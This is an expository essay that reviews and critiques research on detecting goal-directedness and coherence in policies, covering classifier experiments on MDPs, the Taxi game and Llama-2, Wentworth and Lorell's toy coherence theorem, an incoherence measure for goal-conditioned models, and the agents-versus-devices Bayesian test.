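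Logistic regression falls short of this because its estimate can only rise or only fall as the number of self-loops increases, whereas the ratio is highest for policies with exactly one self-loop. If we fit it to the exact probabilities, it gives "go to A" a 48 per cent chance of having come from a reward, so it wrongly classifies that policy as random. Its overall accuracy is 52 per cent.

With random state rewards, logistic regression on these two features does no better than chance. Reward-optimal policies always have exactly one self-loop, and random policies have one on average, so the average doesn't distinguish the groups. The best possible classifier would call a policy reward-optimal when it has exactly one self-loop, and would be right 75 per cent of the time. An accuracy near 50 per cent may therefore mean that the classifier is unsuitable rather than that the two groups are alike.

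The raw inputs cause a similar problem. Whether action 3 in some state is a self-loop depends on the policy and the transition table together, but logistic regression weighs each input separately. Xu and Rivera say the raw description needs more processing before a classifier can use it, and suggest a graph neural network, whose structure includes the connections between states.

### Sparse rewards against dense ones

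The classifiers failed to separate policies drawn by sparse-reward sampling from policies drawn by random-reward sampling. Xu and Rivera attribute this to insufficient features and classifiers. Xu, Ngo and Soto also mention that the two sampling schemes gave about the same ratio in these environments. They were a little surprised that the classifiers could estimate each ratio against random policies but not the quotient of the two.

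This is to be expected, though, if the two ratios are nearly equal. Their quotient is then close to 1 for every policy, so even a perfect classifier would be right only slightly more than half the time. In the two-state environment, as γ approaches 1, a perfect classifier can tell random-reward policies from random policies with 62.5 per cent accuracy, and sparse-reward policies from random ones with about 60 per cent. It can tell sparse-reward from random-reward policies with only 54 per cent accuracy, because the sparse scheme is only mildly sparse.

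### Less structured environments

The second failure occurred in environments without the guaranteed self-loops. Xu and Rivera describe MDPs in which each action leads to every state with some randomly chosen probability. They drew 10,000 reward functions, found an optimal policy for each and counted how often each policy came up. The most frequent policy appeared between one and three times, and making the rewards sparser did not change this. They concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly uniformly, which would make them hard to distinguish from random ones. Random deterministic environments gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

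A nearly uniform spread is plausible. If every action can lead to almost any state, the choice of action has little effect on the future, so the optimal action depends mostly on the immediate reward. In the extreme case where "stay" and "move" both lead to A or B with probability ½, random transition rewards make all four policies equally likely to be optimal, just as at γ = 0.

However, the count is weak evidence for uniformity. If the environments had ten states and four actions, as in the main experiment, there are 1,048,576 possible policies, and 10,000 draws contain 49,995,000 pairs. If all policies were equally likely, about 48 of these pairs would match, and some policy would be drawn three times in roughly one run out of seven. Uniform sampling would therefore produce a highest count of two or three, but so would moderately uneven sampling.

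For example, suppose half of the policies had a coherence ratio of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The best possible classifier could then tell reward-optimal policies from random ones with 62.5 per cent accuracy. The expected number of coinciding pairs is proportional to the average squared ratio, so it would rise from 48 to 60. Some policy would come up three times in 23 per cent of runs instead of 14 per cent, but the highest count would usually still be two. Even a policy with a ratio of 100 would appear only about once in 10,000 draws.

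Counting how often the most frequent policy appears would reveal strong and widespread unevenness. If all the optimal policies were spread evenly over 1 per cent of the possible policies, the most frequent would typically appear six or seven times. Counting all pairs of matching policies over several runs would be a more sensitive test.

Xu and Rivera give the number of draws for this test but not the number of states and actions. The lower end of their range suggests that the environments did not always have ten states and four actions. At that size, the chance of 10,000 draws without a repeat is below one in 10²⁰, and an uneven distribution makes repeats more likely. So unless the range is loosely worded, at least some environments had more policies, which made the test even weaker. With fifteen states and four actions, a policy with a ratio of 1,000 would appear in fewer than one run in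 a hundred.

### The taxi game

In Taxi, a game from OpenAI's Gym collection of test environments, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a destination. The game has 500 states and six actions. Xu and Rivera used Q-learning instead of solving for exactly optimal policies. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. They trained 100 tables for 10,000 episodes each, 50 with a random reward on every state and 50 with rewards on only 1 per cent of the states. The policy from each table takes the action with the highest estimate.

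Xu and Rivera then trained graph neural networks to tell the two groups apart. With enough training, the test loss fell below 0.2, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 82 per cent. Always answering "50 per cent" gives a loss of 0.69. But the test sets contained only about 20 policies, and Xu and Rivera kept the classifiers whose test loss was below 0.6. Selecting on test loss makes the classifiers look better than they would on new policies. In an earlier round of the experiment, in April 2024, only about one training run in eight converged.

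To test whether the classifiers had picked up something like goal-directedness, Xu and Rivera applied them to policies from outside the training data. Policies trained on Taxi's normal reward scored as strongly reward-optimal against a random baseline. However, to avoid numerical problems, they had trained the tables for this comparison for only ten episodes, in which a table with 3,000 entries learns very little about delivering passengers. The classifier may have responded to traces of Q-learning instead. For example, if a table starts out filled with zeros, any state the taxi never visits keeps six equal entries. A rule that takes the first of them gives the same action in all such states, a pattern that a uniformly random policy lacks.

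Xu and Rivera expected policies improved by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations, to score higher than the originals. The improved policies scored about the same, and the classifiers were less confident about them. Xu and Rivera made another set of policies by changing the action in about half of the states where a trained policy stays put, so that the taxi moved. To their surprise, these scored higher than the unaltered policies. This fits the earlier finding that self-loops lower the score, and it means that random changes can make a policy look more goal-directed.

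The clearest failure involved deliberately damaged policies. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. No assignment of values to a distant final state could justify the resulting behavior, a condition that a commenter on the first post had proposed. Damaged policies had seemed to score lower in the April round, as expected, but in the October paper they scored about the same as undamaged ones.

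Xu and Rivera then swapped action 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5 throughout the damaged policies. In Taxi, this exchanges south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The swap made the taxi drive in the opposite direction, but the scores still did not change. Picking up and dropping off usually leave the taxi where it is, so the swap mostly preserves which states the policy stays in. Xu and Rivera concluded that their classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays put.

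The two rounds also gave different results on the effect of training. In April, policies trained on Taxi's normal reward resembled those trained on rewards at terminal states only, until about 10,000 episodes. The classifier's score for them then began to fall. The classifier was trained on policies with 1,000 episodes of training, so the decline may only show that it doesn't generalise to much longer training. In October, the classifiers clearly grouped Taxi policies with those trained on dense rewards, however long the training lasted. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can collect the large reward for a delivery only once, whereas a policy with a random sparse reward can return to a rewarded state repeatedly.

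The result also depends on how "sparse" is defined. When Xu and Rivera put rewards on 10 per cent of the states instead of 1 per cent, all the tested policies scored much closer to the sparse group. They describe the Taxi results as inconclusive and report them in an appendix.

### A language model with sparse and dense losses

The last experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the actual text. Xu and Rivera trained some copies with a "dense" loss, which counts every token in a sequence, and others with a "sparse" loss, which counts only one or ten tokens chosen at random. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. They then tested whether a classifier could identify, from a model's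 internal activations, which loss the model was trained with.

Xu and Rivera trained the classifier on models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on models trained on a different set, Orca-Math. It ranked the one-token models as the most sparse, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense ones. A classifier trained only on ten-token and dense models still ranked the one-token models as sparser than the ten-token ones. Accuracy for the dense loss exceeded 70 per cent, and changing the random seed made little difference. Xu and Rivera also tested a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and gives one training signal per sequence. The classifier labelled this model as sparse about 66 per cent of the time, a result they call tentative.

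These classifiers detect something that carries over from one dataset to another, but it is less clear that this has to do with goals. If we choose a token at random and count only its loss, the expected loss is the average over all tokens, which is the dense loss. Sparse and dense training therefore favour the same predictions on average, but sparse training has noisier updates, and the classifiers may have learned to recognise that noise. In an MDP, by contrast, removing most of the rewards changes which policies are optimal. One passage in the appendix describes code that takes the last few tokens instead of random ones, and in that case the two losses would favour different predictions.

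Xu and Rivera say that the classifiers may have picked up features of the fine-tuning process, and that they have not shown the classifiers to generalise from one type of model to another. The experiment also relies on the comparison between sparse and dense rewards that failed in the ten-state environments.

### What the classifiers measure

When a classifier receives only a few features, its odds estimate how often reward-optimal policies have those features, divided by how often random policies have them. This equals the average ratio of all the policies that share the features, so the classifier cannot estimate the ratio of an individual policy. If self-loops are the only input, two policies with one self-loop each get the same score, even if one leads to the best part of the environment and the other gets stuck as early as possible. The Taxi classifiers received the whole policy, but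 their insensitivity to swapped actions suggests that they had also reduced it to a few features.

The way a solver breaks ties can also affect the score. Sparse-reward sampling should choose evenly among tied optimal policies, but solvers usually return one policy and break ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first action listed. In the two-state environment with one rewarded transition, splitting ties evenly gave ratios from 0.5 for "stay everywhere" to 1.5 for "always move". If the solver always breaks ties in favor of "stay", all four ratios become 1 and self-loops predict nothing. If it breaks them in favor of "move", the range widens to between 0 and 2, and self-loops predict more than they should.

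With ten states, a single penalty leaves 3 × 4⁹ = 786,432 policies tied for optimal. But only one sparse draw in forty has a single rewarded transition, and ties become rarer as more transitions have rewards. When every transition has a random reward, ties have probability zero, and the classifiers still gave roughly similar results. Tie-breaking could therefore have affected the sparse-reward accuracies, but it can't fully explain the role of self-loops.

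In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more general objection to looking for goals inside a system. Two systems can pursue the same goal with different internal mechanisms, so a classifier trained on examples of one mechanism may not recognise another. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. Their example is a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow and has no internal representation of cheese.

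To test whether goals leave recognisable traces, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that their classifiers may have been unsuitable for the problem.

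Rajcic and Søgaard used weights, while Xu and Rivera used activations in the Llama experiment and did better than chance. The question was also different, because every network in Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment had learned a task, and the classifiers had to identify which one. The classifiers' failure to do so doesn't show that a classifier couldn't distinguish systems with goals from systems without them.

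Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that any goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits a particular modelling framework, not an objective property of the system. Xu and Rivera partly accept this, since they define a goal-directed system as one that an observer can describe well as having a goal. Their Taxi scores also changed with the comparison group.

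## Allowing only rewards on the final state

Every policy is optimal for some transition reward, because the reward function can reward each action as the system takes it. In a comment on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed removing these immediate rewards. He argued that if we are interested in long-range goals, we should ask whether a system's behaviour would be optimal for a reward that arrives only much later.

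Until that reward arrives, the Bellman optimality equation has no reward term:

V(s) = the highest expected V of the next state, over all actions in s.

If we know the values a system assigns to states, we can check this equation one state at a time, without knowing the goal. If we have only a policy, we can ask whether any values satisfy the equation and make the policy's actions optimal. Wentworth suggested handling unknown transition probabilities by asking whether any probabilities would make the values fit. His example of a policy that fits no distant goal was "always move", which implies contradictory preferences between A and B. Equal values still fit this policy, so he added that the goal must be non-trivial.

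Richard Ngo replied with a version that rewards only terminal states, where a run ends. He noted that this amounts to rewarding only self-loops. A coherent policy should then take the shortest path to whichever terminal state it ends in. For any two terminal states it uses, it should consistently favour one and choose the other only when that saves at least some fixed number of steps. These preferences should also form a ranking of all the terminal states, though Ngo would allow a few contradictions.

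"Stay everywhere", which goes to A unless B is at least one step closer, passes Ngo's version of the test. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for staying in A, this policy is optimal if the reward for staying in B is anywhere from 0.9 to about 1.11, because a slightly higher reward doesn't make up for the delay in reaching it. "Always move" fails because it never reaches a terminal state and so gets no reward. In Wentworth's version, the reward comes at a fixed time, so a detour doesn't reduce it, and "stay everywhere" fails too.

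### Checking values without knowing the goal

Wentworth developed the idea in April 2024 in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. His example is a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, using operations such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. The score depends only on the final number. The player can play efficiently by keeping a table, or cache, of the best final score still achievable from each number at each turn. From 23, the player can get to 22, 23, 25 or 70 in one turn, so the entry for 23 at turn 5 must equal the largest of the entries for those four numbers at turn 6.

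The scores appear only in the table's last column. The conditions on the earlier columns depend on the rules of the game and are the same for every goal, so a single entry that violates them shows that the table is wrong.

Wentworth infers that a system acting on such a table does not maximise any utility over final states. This is too strong, because wrong values can still lead to the right actions. Suppose that ending in A is worth 1 and ending in B is worth 0. One step before the end, both states should have the value 1, since the system can still reach A from either. If the table gives 5 for A and 3 for B, it violates the condition, but a system that follows it goes to A and stays there, which is optimal. We therefore have to test the policy itself to find out whether a system's behaviour fits a distant goal.

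The result of that test depends on how we treat ties. Under a strict rule, the system has to choose at random among equally good actions, so a policy that never randomises can pass only if no actions tie. Under a looser rule, the system may choose any of them, and we have to exclude equal values separately. The strict rule is too demanding for the two-state environment. With two or more steps left, A and B are equally valuable because both lead to the better final state, so the system would have to randomise, and all four policies fail, including "go to A".

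### The theorem and its proof

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which Wentworth and David Lorell published in August 2024, uses the looser rule. The environment is deterministic and runs until a final time T. The only reward is the value v(x) of the final state x. The policy may choose differently at different times. It reveals a preference for X over Y when it goes to X but could have gone to Y.

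By the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final values are equal. These are exactly the policies whose revealed preferences are inconsistent between all final states, directly or through a chain of other states.

The proof works backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the best final value that the system can still reach from state s at time t. At the end, V(s, T) = v(s), and before that

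V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1),

where the maximum runs over the states s′ that are one step away from s. This calculation is called backward induction. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest value.

Now suppose two states both allow a move to X or Y at time t, and the policy goes to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires V(X, t) ≥ V(Y, t) and the second requires V(Y, t) ≥ V(X, t), so the two values must be equal.

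Even if X and Y are far from the end, their equal values imply that two final states have equal values. An optimal policy that continues from X ends in a state worth exactly V(X, t), and one that continues from Y ends in a state worth V(Y, t), so those final states are worth the same. Each inconsistency gives such an equality, and equalities that share a state can be chained. If the chain connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have the same value.

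We still need to construct non-uniform values for the case where the chain leaves some states unconnected. Put final states that must have equal values into the same group. Whenever the policy ends in one group but could have ended in another, the group it ends in must be worth at least as much as the other. If these comparisons never form a cycle, we can list the groups from worst to best and use each group's position in the list as its value. The policy is then optimal, and the values are not all equal.

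Wentworth and Lorell say that a circle would be another inconsistency, but their definition compares two choices between the same pair of options, and some circles contain no such pair. In an example from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a system with one step left always exchanges a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie, though it could keep what it has. No two choices conflict directly, because no pair of options comes up twice. But for every exchange to be optimal, the carrot must be worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, so all three must have equal value. The theorem holds if circles like this one also count as inconsistencies.

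Economists have a similar result for consumers, Afriat's theorem, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies to the choices of AI models. According to the theorem, choices from a range of budgets are consistent with maximising some utility function exactly when they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which rules out certain cycles in the preferences those choices reveal. Economists usually exclude a constant utility by assuming that people prefer having more to having less. An MDP doesn't specify which states contain more, so the toy theorem has to exclude uniform values explicitly.

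### How much the test rules out

In the two-state environment, "stay everywhere" fails. With one step left, it chooses A over B from A, and B over A from B, so it is optimal only if v(A) = v(B). "Always move" makes the opposite choices and fails for the same reason. "Go to A" passes with v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0, and "go to B" passes with the values swapped.

When only the final state is rewarded, only the last action matters. Whatever the system does before then, it can still reach either final state, so every earlier action is optimal. A policy that may change over time could act arbitrarily until the last step, then go to A and pass the test. The same is true in any environment where each state can reach every other in one step.

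Suppose such an environment has n states. At the last step, the policy sends each state to some destination, and every destination must have the highest value. If the policy sends nothing to some state, we can give that state a lower value, and the policy passes. It fails only if every state is the destination of exactly one state, which makes the last step a permutation. Of the nⁿ ways to assign destinations, n! are permutations.

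A stricter test would require all the final values to differ. Only one state could then have the highest value, and the policy would have to send every state to it, so n of the nⁿ assignments would pass.

| States | Possible last steps | Fail if values can't all be equal | Pass if all values must differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 (50 per cent) | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 (22 per cent) | 3 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 (3.8 per cent) | 5 |
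| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 (0.036 per cent) | 10 |

The two requirements are equivalent when there are two states, but with ten states nearly every policy meets one and almost none meets the other. If the last step picks a next state at random for each of the ten states, an average of 3.5 states are never picked. That last step is optimal for a system that wants only to avoid ending up in those states. Whether a random policy looks goal-directed therefore depends on whether we count such a mild aversion as a goal.

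The permutation rule holds more widely for policies that choose the same way at every time step. The system only needs to be able to stay in any state and eventually get from any state to any other. A policy that never enters some state passes, because it is optimal when that state has value 0 and all the others have value 1. A permutation fails, because it is optimal only when all the values are equal. If they aren't, the states with the highest value can stay where they are with one step left, so an optimal policy must send each of them to a state with the highest value. A permutation never sends two states to the same destination, so these moves use up all the highest-value states. But some other state can also move to one of them, and the permutation sends it elsewhere, so the permutation isn't optimal.

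Endless circling through a ring of ten states therefore fails the test, although its coherence ratio was 256.5 when a single transition had a reward. But most random policies in the ten-state environments of *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* would pass the test. Fewer than one random policy in a thousand is a permutation if the three actions other than the guaranteed self-loop lead to randomly drawn states.

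The same argument works for a discounted state reward at every step, with the optimal values V\* in place of the final values. So postponing the reward doesn't change which of these policies pass. "Always move" fails because the reward can't depend on the transition.

Postponing the reward affects which values fit a policy. Suppose there are three rooms in a row, and the system can stay where it is or walk to a neighbouring room. A policy stays in either end room and goes right from the middle. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.95, 0 and 1 from left to right at every step, it is the only optimal policy, because walking from the left room to the right one loses more reward than it gains. If only the final state counts and there are at least two steps, the system can walk from one end room to the other without losing any reward. The policy then fits only values that are equal for the two end rooms,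 so no values would fit it if they all had to differ.

Requiring that the final states' values not all be equal can also be too weak, for a reason unrelated to the policy. If a locked door separates two groups of rooms, we can give every room on one side the value 1 and every room on the other side the value 0. No action can change which side the system ends on, so every policy is optimal. The values differ, but the reward is still trivial in the sense used so far. A sounder condition is that at least one policy is not optimal.

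Wentworth and Lorell say that the result extends easily to policies that are only nearly optimal. If a policy always gets within ε of the best achievable value, an inconsistent preference between two states implies that their values differ by at most ε. This is right, but a policy can fail the exact test and still perform well. For example, a policy might permute ten states that can all reach one another, where nine are worth 1 as final states and one is worth 0. From a random start, it ends in the bad state one time in ten, so it fails the test but achieves 90 per cent of the best possible average. By the same measure, "stay everywhere" achieves 50 per cent in the two-state environment.

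### Paths that never meet

An inconsistency requires two situations that offer some of the same destinations. In a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Steve Byrnes pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that no inconsistency can arise if the system always starts in the same place and the environment branches like a tree. There is then only one way to reach each final state, so every path is the best way to reach the state where it ends.

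Either of Byrnes's two conditions can make the test empty on its own. If we judge a policy only from a fixed start, we can make it optimal by giving the final state it reaches the value 1 and all others 0, whether or not paths meet elsewhere. If paths never meet, we can make any policy optimal from every state by setting the value of each final state to minus the number of times the path to it departs from the policy. Following the policy from any state adds no further departures, so it is always best.

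A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* observed that language models are usually described this way, with the text so far as the state and each action adding a token. Once two texts diverge, they never become the same again, so every model that picks its tokens by a fixed rule is coherent. The commenter found this unsatisfying but saw no easy replacement for the description.

Putting history into the state has the same effect in any environment. Another commenter imagined a building with a front door and a side door, each leading to prize rooms A and B. A policy that chooses A from the front and B from the side can be optimal only if both rooms have the same value. But if the final state records which door the system used, "room A from the front" and "room A from the side" are different states and can have different values. Wentworth confirmed that the theorem applies only where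 different paths lead to the same state.

If the laws of nature preserve all information, a preference about the path, such as never using one's little finger, corresponds to some extremely complicated preference about the final state, such as the positions of molecules in 2050. Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many paths lead to the same outcome. For example, someone who cares only about what a ledger says in 2050 can do anything for 25 years and then break in and change it. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would describe the preference as one about the path.

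His answer is sensible, but it requires someone to decide which differences between final states count. The more detail an observer includes in the description of the world, the fewer inconsistencies they will find, and with fine enough detail nearly every system will look coherent. In the two-state environment, for example, "always move" would pass if the state recorded the number of moves, because each final state's value could equal that number.

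### Rewards along the way

Another commenter asked whether the theorem would still hold with a second reward at some intermediate time. Wentworth replied that it can cover occasional rewards as long as there are long stretches without any. The post compares this to electric fields. Any field could come from some arrangement of charges, so seeing a field tells us little if charges could be anywhere. But in a region without charges, the field has to obey strict equations. Wentworth and Lorell treat rewards as the charges, and say that coherence restricts behaviour only between rewards.

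They think this also answers the objection that some utility function fits any behaviour. The utility functions that fit an incoherent system must mostly concern things close to it in time, so they don't describe long-range planning. The two-state environment supports a narrower claim, that a reward in the near future helps "always move" only if it can depend on the action as well as the state. In the discussion of caches, Wentworth's proof that a short-term utility can produce any table of values also lets that utility depend on the time, the state and the action.

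Restricting rewards to the distant future also excludes some ordinary agents. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* described Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably at every step. His behaviour may not maximise any utility over final states, but it would be odd to conclude that he has no goals. The test can also accept systems that most people wouldn't call agents, such as a marble in a bowl, which follows "go to A".

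### States the system cannot see

The theorem assumes that the system always knows its current state. Wentworth and Lorell expect random transitions to cause little trouble, because the proof can use the expected value of the next state instead of its actual value. But uncertainty about the current state, they write, "completely destroys the proof". The system can then no longer use a value function over the earlier states. It may also have good reason to change the world just to store information, as a person does by writing a note.

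Suppose the system cannot tell A from B. It has to choose the same button in both states, so the only available policies that don't randomise or change over time are "stay everywhere" and "always move". If it is equally likely to start in A or B, both policies end in each state with probability ½, so both are optimal among the available policies for every pair of final values, including v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0. An observer who doesn't know that the system can't tell the states apart will say that both policies fail. A fair test would have to account for what the system can observe. Wentworth and Lorell would also like to derive the system's beliefs from its behaviour, as some older theorems do for choices under uncertainty.

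### Does the theorem assume what it should prove?

Most representation theorems start with preferences and show that, under certain conditions, a utility function represents them. The toy theorem starts with values on final states and identifies which policies maximise them. One commenter objected that this assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to establish. Wentworth replied with a separate argument that optimising part of the world, meaning steering it towards certain states, is equivalent to maximising some utility over that part. On this view, the theorem adds a policy that does the steering.

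The commenter was not persuaded, because one can usually choose a description of the world under which a system steers towards whatever it brings about. He also thought there was a large gap between having some preferences about the future and relentlessly maximising them. Byrnes preferred to drop the theorems from the argument for AI risk, say directly that systems with preferences about the distant future are dangerous, and then discuss whether anyone is likely to build them.

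I think the objection rules out using the theorem to predict that capable systems will have long-range goals. The theorem still works as a test, because a policy that fails it can't be optimal for any non-uniform final values.

The theorem also avoids a problem with older coherence arguments, which claim that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Critics point out that the theorems usually cited don't establish this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, contains no result about such strategies. One of its axioms, completeness, requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. But an agent's preferences may be incomplete, as when someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album and still can't after a dollar is added to the egg. Such an agent can avoid choosing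 a worse strategy by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

The toy theorem doesn't involve exploitation, so this criticism doesn't refute it. But final values rank every pair of states, which rules out gaps in preferences. If a system stays where it is because it can't rank A against B, it follows "stay everywhere". Only equal values fit that policy, so the system looks indifferent under the test. To distinguish a gap from indifference, an observer would have to improve A slightly and check whether the system in B now moves to A, which an indifferent system would do but one with a gap might not.

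### Incoherence when the reward is known

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) gives a newer definition of "incoherence" as a mismatch between a system's choices and its own later behaviour. The paper studies models that learn to predict actions and then choose them by conditioning on a successful outcome. Such a model estimates how likely each action is to succeed if later actions follow the patterns in its training data. But when it acts, it chooses those later actions by conditioning on success too.

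In the paper's example, a runner in a mountain race chooses between a ridge and a forest. On the ridge, one trail leads quickly to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. Both forest trails lead slowly to the finish. A quick finish always counts as a success, and a slow one does so with probability ¾. If the training data contain random choices, runners succeed half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest, so the model picks the forest with probability 3/5. But once on the ridge, the model would always take the trail to the finish, because the other one never leads to success. Since the model would act this way, the ridge is its better choice.

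To measure the mismatch, Karwowski and Douglas calculate how well each action turns out if the policy makes all the later choices. They then construct a "soft" policy that gives better actions a higher probability. In the standard version, the probability is proportional to the chance of success, so in the race the soft policy picks the ridge with probability 4/7. Incoherence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of paths that the original and soft policies produce. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they match.

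A policy can have zero incoherence without being optimal. Suppose a runner would always take the wrong trail on the ridge, and therefore always chooses the forest, where it picks either trail at random. Choosing the forest is correct given what the runner would do on the ridge, and the measure doesn't count the mistake on the ridge because the runner never goes there.

In the two-state environment, the measure unexpectedly rates "go to A", which would return to A after a disturbance, as more incoherent than "stay everywhere", which would not. Suppose a run starts in A and lasts ten steps. Success is certain if the run ends in A and has probability ½ if it ends in B. Both policies then stay in A throughout. Under "stay everywhere", a move to B would be permanent, so the soft policy stays in A with probability ⅔ at each step, and the incoherence is 10 × ln 1.5, or about 4.1. "Go to A" would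 correct any early move to B. Because early mistakes therefore don't matter, the soft policy chooses at random at each of the first nine steps and stays in A with probability ⅔ at the last, which gives an incoherence of 9 × ln 2 + ln 1.5, or about 6.6.

Karwowski and Douglas use the measure mainly to study training. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions never lowers its return, and that the model approaches an optimal policy if it initially gives every action a nonzero probability. In 140 random MDPs with 4 to 122 states, they retrained a random policy four times. Return rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98 within each environment. This supports their suggestion that incoherence could help engineers monitor training, though they tested it only in small environments where they could calculate everything exactly.

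Unlike the toy theorem, this definition requires a reward to assess a policy. An observer who doesn't know the reward could look for one that minimizes incoherence, but this search would always succeed, because any deterministic policy has zero incoherence under a reward of 0 for obeying the policy and minus infinity for disobeying it.

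## Charging for the complexity of the reward

Restricting rewards to the final state excludes rewards tailored to a policy, but it also excludes ordinary goals about how to act, such as Bob's wish to behave honourably. An alternative is to allow every reward function but penalise complicated ones. In an environment with many states, a reward of 0 for obeying a given policy and −1 for disobeying it usually needs a long description, because the description contains the whole policy, while a reward for being in one particular state needs only a short one. If a reward with a short description accounts for a long list of actions, it explains something about the behaviour.

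### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a description of x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. To turn complexity into a probability, one can give each reward function R a weight of 2^−K(R), so every extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1.

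The length of a program depends on the programming language, also called the reference machine. Switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for very complex objects, but the number can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone could design a language in which a favoured explanation has the name "0" and all its rivals have extremely long names. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. No program can compute K for every object either, so a practical test needs a cruder measure or a short list of candidates.

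### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two explanations are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo has a policy network that can play well without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

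To compare the two kinds of explanation, "Agents and Devices" defines a device as a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent has a utility function, and it takes an action that is best for that function with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. An observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, so each hypothesis is a weighted average, or mixture, over many candidates. In the theoretical version, each extra bit in a candidate's description halves its weight.

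The agent mixture also averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose there are |A| actions, one of them is best at each step, and the system takes the best action in k of T steps. The average probability of its actions is then

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × (|A| − 1)^(T − k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. A system that never errs gets 1/(T + 1), which shrinks slowly as T grows. Occasional mistakes make the probability shrink much faster.

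Let D be the probability of the observed actions under the device mixture, and G their probability under the agent mixture. If both hypotheses start with probability ½, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | actions) = G / (D + G).

### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture gave equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon, so the experiments did not test the charge for complicated goals. A device could react only to what was in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its own last move. This gives 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, deterministic devices. The device mixture also included devices that chose randomly among the four moves, with any probabilities in each context.

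The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
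| turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| changes goal midway, model with one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| changes goal midway, model that allows changes | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The odds favour an agent by about 940 to 1 when the system goes directly to the magenta balloon. They rise to almost 100,000 to 1 when it takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon, even though it uses nearly twice as many steps as it needs. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

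The wall-follower's classification as a device depends partly on the list of goals, because the four in the mixture don't include avoiding walls, which it might seem to want. The random walk gets a 92 per cent probability of being a device, but neither the agent nor the device explanation is good. Giving each move a probability of ¼ would score 138.6, better than both. The method allows only those two explanations, so it has to choose between them.

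We can apply the same formulas to the two-state environment. Suppose an observer puts a system into each state ten times and records what it does. The device mixture has a separate, unknown probability of staying for each state, and the possible goals are A and B. If the system follows "go to A", its actions have a probability of 1/121 under the device mixture and 1/21 under the agent mixture, so the probability that the system is an agent is 85 per cent. A system that follows "stay everywhere" takes the right action half the time for either goal, so the probability that it is an agent is about 3 in 100,000. The same is true of a system that follows "always move".

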